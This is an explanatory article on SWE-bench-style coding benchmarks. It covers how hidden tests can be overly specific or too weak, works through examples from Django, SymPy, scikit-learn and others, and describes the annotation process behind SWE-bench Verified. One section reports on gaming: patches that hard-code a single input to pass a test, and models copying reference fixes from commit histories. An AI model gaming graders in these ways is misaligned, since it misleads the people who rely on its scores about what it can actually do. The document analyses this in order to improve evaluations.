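# Underspecified issues and overly specific tests in software engineering benchmarks

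## How does a coding benchmark decide that a fix is correct?

A software engineering benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic grader, used to measure how well AI systems can work on real software. The system being tested is usually an agent, a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The agent receives a problem description and a program's source code, and it returns a patch, which is a file listing the lines to remove and add. The grader then runs tests on the patched program. The agent never sees these tests, and their results alone determine whether the task counts as solved.

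The best-known benchmark of this kind is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,294 tasks drawn from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The best model in the first experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of them. Successors such as SWE-bench Verified, a subset screened by human annotators, and SWE-Bench Pro have since replaced the original but keep its format. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading score on Verified had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026, and raises the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. A grader that wrongly fails some correct answers has little effect on the results when models solve 2 percent of the tasks, but at 80 percent its mistakes may account for a good part of the remaining failures.

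Many of those mistakes happen because a task's description and tests don't match well. A description is underspecified if it leaves open what a successful fix must do. A hidden test is overly specific if it requires a detail that the description leaves open, so that some correct fixes fail. Following one task from its source to its grade shows how both problems can end up in the same task.

### From a bug report to a task

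Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. Its `subplots` function lays out several charts in a single figure, and the options `sharex` and `sharey` control whether the charts share an axis. A user reported on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, that the function accepted `True` and `False` for these options but stopped with an error when given 1 or 0. Python programmers often treat 1 and 0 as interchangeable with `True` and `False`, and the user expected the function to do the same.

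Developers call such a report an issue. It may describe a bug, as here, or request a new feature. Another developer responded with a pull request (a proposed change to the code), which the project's maintainers merged into the library. The pull request changed both the file that handles the two options and the project's tests.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from the 12 projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed a test file, which left 11,407. A script then split each pull request into hidden tests, which were the changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a reference fix, which was everything else. The benchmark treats this reference fix, also called the gold patch, as one known correct answer. The title and body of the issue became the task description. Comments posted before the pull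 request's first commit (saved change) went into a separate field of hints, which Jimenez and colleagues left out of their experiments.

Next they rolled each project back to the commit from which the pull request had started, so that the bug was present again. They ran the hidden tests once on this old code and once more after applying the reference fix. Two lists came out of the comparison:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. They stand for the problem in the issue.
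- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after. They guard the behaviour that already worked.

Jimenez and colleagues discarded candidates that would not install or run, or that lacked a FAIL_TO_PASS test, which left 2,294 tasks. Of these, 850 came from the web framework Django and 11 from the smaller framework Flask. The median task has a 140-word description, a codebase of just under 1,900 files and a reference fix of about 15 lines. It has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests and one FAIL_TO_PASS test, so in a typical task only one test checks whether the issue is fixed.

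### The grade

Claude 2 attempted the matplotlib task once, in a generous setting where it received both the issue and the source file that the reference fix edits. The old code converted `True` and `False` into the words "all" and "none", and rejected any other value outside a short list of words. Claude 2 added two conditions so that values equal to 1 or 0 were converted in the same way. The reference fix, written by matplotlib's developer, goes further by treating every value that is not text as true or false, and it also deletes an old warning.

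The grader restores the project to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. If the patch does not apply, even after an automatic repair of its formatting, the score is zero. Otherwise, every test on the two lists must pass, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, and no person reads the patch. Claude 2's patch passed the one FAIL_TO_PASS test and all 39 PASS_TO_PASS tests, so the task counted as resolved. A model's score on the benchmark is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

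The grader never compares the patch with the reference fix. Jimenez and colleagues count this as a strength because it leaves models free to find their own solutions, but how free they are depends on the tests. In the matplotlib example, the reference fix treats the number 2 as true, while Claude 2's patch still causes an error. The user had asked only about 1 and 0. If the developer had added a line to the test that called `subplots` with `sharey=2`, the reference fix would have passed and Claude 2's patch would have failed, and nothing in the way the benchmark was built would have caught the problem.

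### Why a pull request's tests are a doubtful standard

A developer who writes a test for a pull request already knows the fix. The test is meant to confirm that this fix works and to catch later changes that break it. Checking the exact wording of an error message does no harm for those purposes, because the message is already in the code. It causes problems when someone else's code has to pass the same test. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) say in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that developers wrote or edited most of these tests to confirm one working fix, "not to accept every fix that works".

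OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, attributes part of the problem to how people use issues and pull requests. These are tools for human collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the merged code and the tests do not always match. The agent is given only the opening message of the conversation, but the tests come from the end of it.

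*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which the test requires details that the issue doesn't mention. A user reported that a text-processing function ignored its `copy` option, and ended by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" A reader might make the option work, remove it, or conclude that the behaviour was intended. The project's developers chose to deprecate the option, keeping it temporarily with a warning that it would be removed. Their test requires the exact wording of that warning, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24. They settled on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for an agent to solve.

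Other tasks have no such gap. In one from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, the reporter showed that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test calls the function with the same input and checks that it returns the matching algebraic expression. Anyone who fixed the crash properly would pass, even without knowing about the pull request.

Jimenez and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2023. They set out to exclude tasks whose tests call functions or classes that first appear in the reference fix, because such names are usually arbitrary and even human developers might find the tests impossible to pass. In practice, they searched the results of the test run on the old code for two Python errors that signal a missing name. The scikit-learn test produces neither error, because the function already exists and runs but gives no warning, so the search did not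 flag the task.

### Two ways for the grade to be wrong

Let S be the set of all patches that satisfy the task as described, and let T be the set of all patches that the tests accept. Every patch falls into one of four groups: in both sets, only in S, only in T, or in neither. The benchmark grades a patch incorrectly if it is in only one of the two sets.

| | The tests accept it (in T) | The tests reject it (outside T) |
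|---|---|---|
| It satisfies the task (in S) | correct pass | false rejection |
| It does not satisfy the task (outside S) | false acceptance | correct fail |

A false rejection is a correct patch that fails the tests, such as a scikit-learn patch that makes the `copy` option work but is still rejected, and a false acceptance is an incorrect patch that passes. A task is sound if the patches that pass its tests are exactly the correct ones, and flawed if either error is possible.

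The procedure that built SWE-bench runs the tests before and after applying the reference fix. This establishes only that the unchanged code fails the tests and the reference fix passes them. Which other patches would pass depends on what the original developer happened to test.

Running the tests shows whether a patch belongs to T, but deciding whether it belongs to S requires interpreting an informal description. Aggarwal and Hu offer a workable rule for judging the tests. They consider competent developers who work on the project and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Every correct fix that these developers might plausibly write should pass. The rule also allows the project's conventions to fill gaps in the description. For example, if every neighbouring function signals bad input with the same type of error, a test can reasonably require that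 type even if the reporter never mentioned it.

Several incompatible behaviours can satisfy an underspecified issue, while an overly specific test accepts only one of them. The scikit-learn task has both faults, and which one to blame is partly a matter of taste. Either adding the required warning to the description or loosening the test could repair the task.

Tests can also make the opposite error and pass patches that don't resolve the issue. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the tests in pull requests are often too weak to catch such patches. In the SymPy task, for example, a patch could pass the new line of the test by checking for the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returning the right expression, while the function still crashed on other inputs. OpenAI describes perfect tests as ones that ignore unimportant implementation details and cannot be passed by shortcuts,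 which would make S and T identical. A finite list of examples can't guarantee this, because a patch can memorise the list, so a more realistic requirement is that S and T agree on the patches that agents actually write.

False acceptances are easier to prove than false rejections, because one wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a patch that fails may be wrong, or it may be correct and the test too strict, and an auditor can tell which only by judging what the description requires. False rejections lower the score and false acceptances raise it, so a benchmark with many of both could still produce a believable percentage. The direction of the error matters for safety work. OpenAI has used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous capabilities, and there a false rejection makes a model look less able to work on its own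 than it is.

### Gaming the grader, and training on it

Gaming, or reward hacking, means getting the grader's approval without doing what the task asked. The SymPy patch that recognises a single input would be a clear case if a model wrote it in order to pass. An honest but incomplete fix can also be a false acceptance, but it is not gaming.

Gaming can produce a correct patch. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past and later changes. A copied reference fix passes the tests and normally resolves the issue too, so it lies in both S and T. The grade is correct for the patch but misleading as a measure of the model's ability, because the model did not work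 out the fix itself. S and T classify patches only by what they do, so recognising gaming also requires knowing how the model produced the patch.

AI developers also use tasks of this kind to train models. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues trained two models on about 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other projects. Those models learned by imitating the fixes in the pull requests, so the training pairs needed no tests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the tests grade the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a passing grade more likely. Researchers have since built pipelines that automatically collect tasks with runnable tests from GitHub, for training as well as measurement. On a benchmark, a false rejection lowers a model's score by one point. In reinforcement learning, it counts against a correct fix, and a false acceptance rewards a wrong one.

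## How can a correct fix fail the hidden tests?

An overly specific test may require something as small as particular punctuation in an error message or as large as a fix for a second bug that nobody described to the agent.

### Exact wording

The scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` option (scikit-learn-14520) is an extreme case because a single test requires several such details. In OpenAI's example, a developer who correctly guesses that the project wants to drop the option still fails unless their code issues a `DeprecationWarning` that includes the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22".

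A milder case is astropy-13033, from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Its `TimeSeries` tables hold measurements over time, and some of their columns must always be present. A user removed a required column called `flux` and got a nonsensical error message: "expected 'time' as the first columns but found 'time'". According to a copy of the report in Lightrun's *TimeSeries*, the user wanted an exception "that informs the users required columns are missing". In an older version of Astropy's source code, the program compares the whole list of required columns with the table's leading columns but prints only the first name from each list, which in this case was `time` for both.

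The developers kept the old sentence and printed the lists in full. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) quotes the resulting test, which requires the words "expected ['time', 'a'] as the first columns but found ['time', 'b']". A fix that reports "required column 'a' is missing" would arguably help the user more, but it fails, as does one that keeps the old sentence and lists the names without square brackets. The paper considers such details impossible to recover from the issue alone, which is true, but the agent also has the code. An agent that changes the old sentence as little as possible has a fair chance of matching the new one. The scikit-learn warning, by contrast, had no earlier version to start from.

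### Names and internal values

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. In pylint-4551, a user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, which are optional notes in Python code about a value's type. For an attribute `a` with the hint `str`, the user hoped to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram.

The developers put part of the new logic in a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. Python runs a file's imports before its tests, so if the name doesn't exist, the import fails, none of the tests run, and the grader counts them all as failures. An agent could write the same logic under another name, or without a helper function, and pyreverse would still draw the right diagram. OpenAI grants that some models might think to create such a function, but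 nothing in the request specifies this name. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks whose tests use newly introduced functions, yet this task passed both their filter and the human screening for SWE-bench Verified.

Tests can also check a value inside the program that no user sees. The issue in django-11790 is a request to restore a login form's HTML attribute `maxlength`, which limits how many characters a visitor can type. The hidden test checks that Django stores the limit internally as the integer 255. A fix that stores it as the text "255", as another part of Django already does, produces the same web page but fails the test. When Aggarwal and Hu regraded 23 failed patches with a test that checks the HTML instead, 22 passed.

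### An arbitrary return value

Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that a visitor could crash a Django page by entering the year 1234567821345678 in its web address. The page used Django's `SelectDateWidget`, which offers separate menus for the day, month and year. One of the widget's functions turned the three numbers into a date. Python cannot handle a year that large in a date, so it raised an error, which the widget did not catch.

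The fix is to catch the error, but the function must then return something in place of a date, and Slak's report doesn't specify what. The hidden test for django-16667 requires the text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu point out that the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. A developer who knows the codebase is more likely to follow that precedent and return the oversized year with its month and day. This removes the crash, and the form would reject that text just as it would reject "0-0-0", but the patch fails the hidden test.

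Slak attached a patch to the ticket and then became the bug's owner. Someone who already has a fix has little reason to specify the return value in the report.

### A repair in a different place

Django's `add` filter adds or joins two values inside a web page template. In *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string*, Paroz reported in one sentence that the filter produced an empty string when one of the values was a lazy string, which is text that Django works out only when needed. Python could not add an ordinary string to a lazy one, and the filter returned an empty string when this error occurred.

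One obvious repair is to have the filter convert lazy strings to ordinary strings before joining them. The commit that closed the ticket, Django's *Fixed #32208 -- Allowed adding lazy() objects*, instead changes the lazy objects themselves so that the `+` operator works on them everywhere. Two of its tests use the filter in a template and check that the result is `stringlazy`. Another adds lazy versions of the integers 4 and 5 and checks that the result is 9, without using the filter. A patch that repairs only the filter passes both template tests but fails the integer test, so it gets no credit for django-13794.

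Paroz asked only about the filter and only about strings. The first test by a maintainer had the same scope. Felisiak attached it to the ticket as *32208-tests.diff* before anyone had taken on the fix, and it joins an ordinary string to a lazy one in a template. The integer test was added only in the commit that made lazy integers addable. That test has some justification, because the error message in the ticket identifies the lazy object as the thing Python could not add, and a developer looking for the root cause might well make the same change as the reference fix.

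### Tests for other problems

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), which means it looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0 as a root, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. A few lines of code that check for this case would resolve the issue.

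The pull request behind sympy-18199 closed this issue and two others, and also extended the function to composite moduli (non-prime values of p). The task description contains only the issue about the missing root, but the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models repair the missing root correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues. Wang and colleagues found a similar task from the Sphinx documentation tool, sphinx-10614, where the pull request closes three issues but the description covers only one. An agent can see that an error message needs some wording, but it has no reason to suspect that these other bugs are part of its job.

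In other tasks, the extra requirement concerns an input that should never occur. The issue in django-12308 is that Django's administration pages don't display a certain field as valid JSON, a common text format for data, and the proposed fix is to call an existing function, `prepare_value`. One test case uses a value that JSON cannot represent and requires the page to display it as Python text. An agent that follows the proposal fails because its code raises an error on that value. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 20 failed patches without this case, and all 20 passed.

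### Details from the later discussion

Maintainers often ask a reporter for more information before anyone starts work. The issue in sympy-20916 describes badly formatted output and gives the output the reporter expected. A maintainer asked for more, and the reporter answered with code containing key information, but the agent receives only the original issue text.

Wang and colleagues count the task as flawed because a maintainer of the project could not work from the report, so a language model would probably struggle with it too. This inference is reasonable, but an agent might still work out the missing information from the code. The django-16667 case is stronger evidence because we can name a correct fix that the test rejects.

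Sometimes maintainers also discuss an issue and agree on a different behaviour from the one it requested, and the tests check for the agreed behaviour. An agent that does what the issue asks then fails because the tests contradict the issue, rather than just checking a detail it left out.

### How several requirements combine

A patch must pass every hidden test, so each additional unstated requirement removes some of the correct fixes that remain. Suppose an issue asks for a clear error, and the test checks both the type of the exception and its exact wording. Suppose also that three in four correct fixes use the expected type and one in twenty use the expected wording. If the two choices are independent, the share of correct fixes that pass is

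0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375,

or just under 4 percent. Requirements that look harmless one by one can add up in the same way. If a test checks ten independent details and nine in ten correct fixes match each of them, only about 35 percent of correct fixes match all ten.

In practice, these choices are rarely independent, since a developer who copies the wording of a neighbouring error message is likely to copy its type too. But if only 5 percent of fixes have the right wording, no more than 5 percent can pass, even if all of those also have the right type. The detail that is hardest to guess limits the pass rate, so a task with one arbitrary message can be close to impossible even if everything else is clear.

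### One gap with two possible repairs

The choice of repairs in the scikit-learn task, adding to the description or loosening the test, exists in the other tasks too.

| Task | What the description could add | How the tests could change |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn-14520 | Deprecate `copy` with this exact warning | Accept any reasonable way of dealing with the ignored option |
| pylint-4551 | Put the logic in a function called `get_annotation` | Check the diagram and drop the import |
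| django-16667 | Return "0-0-0" for oversized numbers | Check that the form rejects the input without a crash |
| django-13794 | Make `+` work on all lazy objects | Drop the integer test |
| sympy-18199 | Include the other two issues | Drop the tests for them |

Adding text to the task description narrows the set of patches that satisfy the task until the tests accept all of them, while loosening the tests widens the set of patches they accept until it includes every patch that satisfies the task.

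Adding the missing requirements to the description changes the task. If the Django description includes "return '0-0-0'", the agent no longer has to decide what the function should return, so the task becomes easier than the one Django's developers faced. sympy-18199 becomes a larger task if its description includes all three issues. Loosening the tests keeps the original request intact, but someone has to write a test that accepts every correct fix and still rejects the wrong ones. That would be hard for the scikit-learn task, because making the option work, removing it and deprecating it share almost no behaviour that a test could check.

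When tests check something the description omits, the problem can be described as a fault in either the tests or the description, and OpenAI has described it both ways. In February 2026, OpenAI called tests "narrow" if they enforce particular implementation details and "wide" if they check functionality missing from the description, and it gave sympy-18199 as an example of a wide test. In its July audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI called the same two problems "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", as its footnotes explain. The second name places the fault in the description instead of the tests. A reader who compared only the labels in the two audits might conclude that the benchmarks have different problems.

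These labels also don't match the ones other researchers use. Aggarwal and Hu call tests "overspecified" if they go beyond the description in either way, so a test for an exact return value and the integer test for lazy objects fall in the same category.

### What the repository can settle

Under OpenAI's July definition, a prompt is underspecified only if it omits a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer. Bug reports are nearly always incomplete, and developers fill many of the gaps by reading the code. OpenAI therefore gave the AI agents that investigated suspicious tasks access to each project's repository, so that they could distinguish ordinary ambiguity from true underspecification.

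Aggarwal and Hu let a project's conventions fill gaps, and they also consider it fair to test the same function with related inputs. They consider it unfair for a test to require an exact message, order or value if a sensible developer could have chosen differently. They add that a description can mention a function without specifying every value and edge case that a test checks.

By this rule, the repository can make a test fair, leave it unfair or even mislead the agent. In astropy, the old error message contains most of the new one but not its brackets. Nothing in pylint's code shows that a new function must be named `get_annotation`. In django-16667, the existing code points to an answer that the test rejects.

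Reasonable people will still disagree about which tests are fair, and this changes the count of flawed tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. They were deliberately strict because they wanted an upper bound. In one task they judged erroneous, the issue describes a failure with negative hours, but the tests also include negative minutes. Under Aggarwal and Hu's rule the test would probably be fair, since a competent developer fixing the handling of negative hours should also think of negative minutes. Brand and Denain estimated that between 5 and 10 percent of all Verified tasks were invalid, and they expected a judge who was more lenient or relied more on the project's conventions to arrive at a figure nearer 5 percent.

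### How often the issue and the pull request disagree

Wang and colleagues examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand. For each task, they collected the issue, the pull request, the discussions of both, the code review and the changed files. They found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68 tasks (13.6 percent) and sorted the mismatches into five patterns.

| Pattern | What happened | Tasks | Likely effect on the grade |
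|---|---|---|---|
| Defective pull request | The reference fix introduced a new bug or solved only part of the problem | 30 | Tests may require faulty behaviour or accept a partial fix |
| Scope creep | The pull request did more than the issue asked | 22 | Correct fixes can fail |
| Incomplete specification | Later discussion completed or changed the issue | 18 | Correct fixes can fail |
| Follow-up pull request | An earlier pull request had already done part of the work | 3 | The task is easier than it looks |
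| Unspecified literal | The tests require an exact value that the issue does not contain | 1 | Correct fixes can fail |

The numbers add up to more than 68 because some tasks fit several patterns. The largest pattern has little to do with overly specific tests. In sympy-13852, for example, the pull request fixed the reported problem but caused random test failures, and the developers had to repair it later. The benchmark still uses that first attempt as the correct answer. The 13.6 percent figure therefore includes tasks whose tests may be too weak, so it does not measure the share of tasks that reject correct fixes.

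However, the study's definitions leave out many overly specific tests. Its "unspecified literal" pattern covers exact values such as strings, numbers and error messages, but not required function names like `get_annotation`. The study puts only one task, astropy-13033, under this pattern. That count seems low even by the study's own definition, since the "0-0-0" in django-16667 also appears to qualify.

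"Incomplete specification" is narrow in a different way. Wang and colleagues apply it only if a maintainer asked the reporter for missing information, or if the maintainers agreed to change what the issue requested. They chose this rule because it depends more on what people in the project did than on an annotator's opinion. But maintainers ask questions when they can't understand a problem, and they seldom need to ask how a fix should word its messages, because they can decide that themselves. When Slak reported the date crash, a maintainer thanked the reporter and accepted the ticket without asking anything, so the missing return value would not count as incomplete specification.

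Other methods therefore give different totals. Aggarwal and Hu's automated judges, which compare only the description with the tests, flagged 23 percent of the same 500 tasks. Wang and colleagues also compared their automated checker with SPICE, a tool that applies the criteria of Verified's human annotators. On 644 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models, their checker flagged 281 and SPICE flagged 143, but they agreed on only 78 of the flagged tasks. The two tools are largely detecting different faults, so the percentage flagged by one is a poor guide to the percentage flagged by the other.

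Wang and colleagues then looked at how 131 agents on the public leaderboard had performed on the 500 tasks. Of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, 14 (41.2 percent) had a mismatch. The share fell steadily as more agents solved a task, down to 5.7 percent among tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Without the 68 mismatched tasks, the agents' scores rose by 2.77 percentage points on average, which implies that the average agent's solve rate was about 20 points lower on mismatched tasks than on the others. Removing these tasks also changed the rank of 84 of the 131 agents, most of them by one or two places.

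Wang and colleagues caution that this correlation does not prove that mismatches cause the failures. Difficult tasks may involve larger changes and longer discussions, which make a mismatch more likely, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Their study found no mismatch in 20 of the 34 unsolved tasks, although its definitions would miss some overly specific tests in those tasks. Of the 68 mismatched tasks, 54 were solved by at least one agent, so a mismatch does not necessarily make a task unsolvable.

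## How did human annotators screen tasks for SWE-bench Verified?

Wang and colleagues found these mismatches in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had already passed a human screening meant to remove any with such mismatches. OpenAI carried out the screening in 2024 with the creators of SWE-bench and published the set that August.

### Why OpenAI distrusted the scores

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, which then assigned models a risk level in several categories. The ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" level for autonomy. In early August 2024, the best agents solved 20 percent of SWE-bench and 43 percent of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks. Such low scores could suggest that a model was below the "Medium" level, but only if the agents failed because they couldn't do the work. In *The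 End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a February 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins recalled that staff came to attribute some failures to badly set up problems.

OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults. It also cites concurrent work by Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) in *Agentless*, a paper about a coding system of the same name. They read all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks and found that 10 percent of the issues lacked necessary information, such as the name of a new function or the text of an error message. Another 5 percent suggested a fix that differed from the one the developers chose, and 4.3 percent contained the exact reference fix. Removing these left 249 tasks. This lighter filter changed Agentless's score only slightly, from 32 percent on the full set to 33.7 percent.

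OpenAI listed three faults in the full benchmark: overly specific tests, underspecified issues, and software environments that were hard to set up, which could make tests fail whatever the agent did. To fix the environments, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team built a new grader that runs each task in a Docker container, a sealed package with the right software versions. The research group Epoch AI still excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark. Better software could not fix the other two faults, because someone had to read each issue and its tests.

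### The annotators and their questions

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with experience in Python. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test the candidates, who received detailed feedback and had to pass to take part. The annotators were not necessarily experts in Django, SymPy or the other projects, but they had time to get to know each codebase.

Human annotators reviewed 1,699 tasks that OpenAI had picked at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Three people labelled each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total effort at about 2,265 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per review. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president of research who worked on the project, told Latent Space that three reviews were necessary because an annotator must understand the problem and the patch in the context of a whole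 codebase. She added that "maybe we should have done more".

OpenAI published the questionnaire as *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. Annotators first looked through the pull request and the relevant code. They then read the issue and imagined that they were experienced engineers who had to resolve it with full access to the codebase but could not ask questions. OpenAI told them to ignore external links and the discussion below the issue, since the agent would see neither.

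Next, annotators studied the reference fix and the tests, and judged whether all reasonable solutions would pass. OpenAI told them to look for functions, variable names and error messages that came from the reference fix but did not appear in the issue. They answered both questions on a four-level scale and had to explain each choice in at least 100 characters.

| Level | Is the issue well specified? | Would all reasonable solutions pass the tests? |
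|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is "clear what is required for a successful solution" | The tests "perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | There are "some blanks to fill in", but the issue has a sensible interpretation | The tests accept most correct solutions but may miss "some unusual solutions" |
| 2 | The issue is "vague and there is room for ambiguity", so it is unclear what success would look like | The tests work, but "some perfectly reasonable solutions may be missed" |
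| 3 | The request is "almost impossible to understand" unless someone supplies more information | The tests are "too narrow/broad" or look for something other than what the issue is about |

Each level came with an example. The scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` option illustrated level 2 for issues and level 3 for tests.

OpenAI treated levels 0 and 1 as minor and levels 2 and 3 as severe enough to discard the task. For the tests, this decision often depended on whether a correct fix that would fail them was "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable". Two careful developers could easily disagree about that, especially in a project neither had worked on.

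The order of the steps may also have influenced the annotators' judgments. They looked at the pull request before judging the issue, and a person who already knows the fix can easily read it into a vague report. Some issues therefore probably seemed clearer to the annotators than they would to an agent. The tests were hard to judge because the annotators had only the reference fix and had to imagine the alternatives. Watkins told Latent Space that it is much easier to find a flawed test when you can compare it with a very capable agent's best attempt.

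Annotators also estimated how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase would need to understand the problem and write the fix. They could choose less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, or more than 4 hours. If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, they could assume that someone had already clarified what the fix should achieve. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and could flag any other major problem, such as tests that were easy to game. The questionnaire had no separate scale for tests that would accept wrong fixes, so annotators had to report that problem mainly through this flag.

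### How often the annotators agreed

OpenAI released the individual labels, so others could measure how consistent they were. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper about automating this kind of review, groups the labels into acceptable (0 or 1) and severe (2 or 3), then selects the tasks that all three annotators placed in the same group. The following breakdown is calculated from its counts and matches OpenAI's published totals to within one task.

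| | No annotator objected | One or two objected | All three objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 1,049 | 589 | 61 |
| Tests | 660 | 718 | 321 |

All three annotators made the same choice about the issue in 65 percent of tasks and about the tests in 58 percent. In most of these cases, they agreed that nothing was seriously wrong. Of the 650 tasks in which at least one annotator objected to the issue, all three objected in only 61. Objections to the tests were more often unanimous, with all three annotators objecting in 321 of the 1,039 tasks in which at least one did.

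Annotators would sometimes agree even if they chose at random. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. Oliva and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.41 for the tests, and give both 0.21 and 0.24 for the issues. All three values are well below 0.67, which they treat as the minimum for reliable labels.

Seven software engineering researchers also tried to repeat the process by applying OpenAI's rubric to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, with two people labelling each task. They spent a week studying OpenAI's labels beforehand and met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. After seven weeks and about 882 hours, their agreement was no better. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issues and from just below zero to 0.39 for the tests. They agreed more on a project they had already discussed in depth, and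 agreed least about the tests for a project that required specialist knowledge they lacked.

Agreement can be low because annotators have different standards or because some of them miss details, and these causes have opposite implications for how to combine the labels. If standards differ, a lone objection may reflect the annotator's standards more than a problem with the task. But a lone objection can also come from the only annotator who noticed that a test requires a particular function name, in which case the other two are wrong. Oliva and colleagues emphasise the differences in standards, but their own experience with unfamiliar projects suggests that missed details also contributed.

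### One objection was enough

OpenAI assumed that annotators would miss problems, so it removed a task if any of its three annotators gave a label of 2 or above on any question. It also removed any task that an annotator had flagged for another major problem.

This rule discards many sound tasks. Suppose that an annotator wrongly objects to one sound task in five and that the three annotators make their mistakes independently. The chance that a sound task survives is

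0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

so the rule removes about 49 percent of the sound tasks. In general, if each annotator wrongly objects with probability f, the share of sound tasks lost is 1 − (1 − f)³. An error rate of only 5 percent would still remove 14 percent of them.

In return, few flawed tasks get through. If each annotator also overlooked 40 percent of flawed tasks, all three would overlook a given flawed task only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4³). The table applies these made-up error rates to 1,000 tasks, 600 sound and 400 flawed.

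| Rule for removing a task | Sound tasks kept | Flawed tasks kept | Flawed share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single annotator objects | 480 | 160 | 25% |
| At least two of three object | 538 | 141 | 21% |
| Any of three objects | 307 | 26 | 8% |

A majority vote would keep far more sound tasks, but about a fifth of the resulting benchmark would be flawed. OpenAI had 1,699 candidates and needed only a few hundred good ones, so the stricter rule made sense. OpenAI acknowledged that the filtering was probably "overzealous" but accepted this in order to be more confident in the remaining tasks.

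The calculation is too optimistic about flawed tasks, however, because annotators often make the same mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that two researchers reviewed the unanimous labels and discarded 148 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue did not give. Adding annotators helps little if they all consider such a test normal. OpenAI's later audit confirmed that flawed tasks had survived the screening.

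By a rough estimate from the alpha values and the counts above, at least two annotators objected to the issue in about 12 to 14 percent of tasks and to the tests in about 38 percent. OpenAI's rule flagged more tasks, 38.3 percent for the issue and 61.1 percent for the tests.

Later projects that borrowed the criteria removed a smaller share of tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven other programming languages, had two annotators label each task and then compare their answers to settle on one label. It removed 34 percent of its 2,456 candidates, leaving 1,632. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app development, excluded 24.8 percent of 541 candidates. These tasks came from different projects and had passed different filters beforehand, so the method of combining labels is only one possible reason for the lower rates.

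### From 1,699 tasks to 500

OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the 1,699 tasks, which left about 539. At least one annotator considered the issue underspecified in 38.3 percent of tasks and thought that the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1 percent. These shares add up to 99.4 percent, but only 68.3 percent of tasks were removed, so at least 31.1 percent of all tasks must have been flagged for both problems. At least four in five tasks with a flagged issue therefore also had flagged tests. This overlap would be expected if annotators often made both complaints about the same gap between the issue and the tests.

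The overlap is much smaller in the other direction, because many tasks with bad tests had a clear issue. Aggarwal and Hu, who reuse the labels to validate their automated judges, found 112 removed tasks in which all three annotators objected to the tests but rated the issue as clear, with no other major problem.

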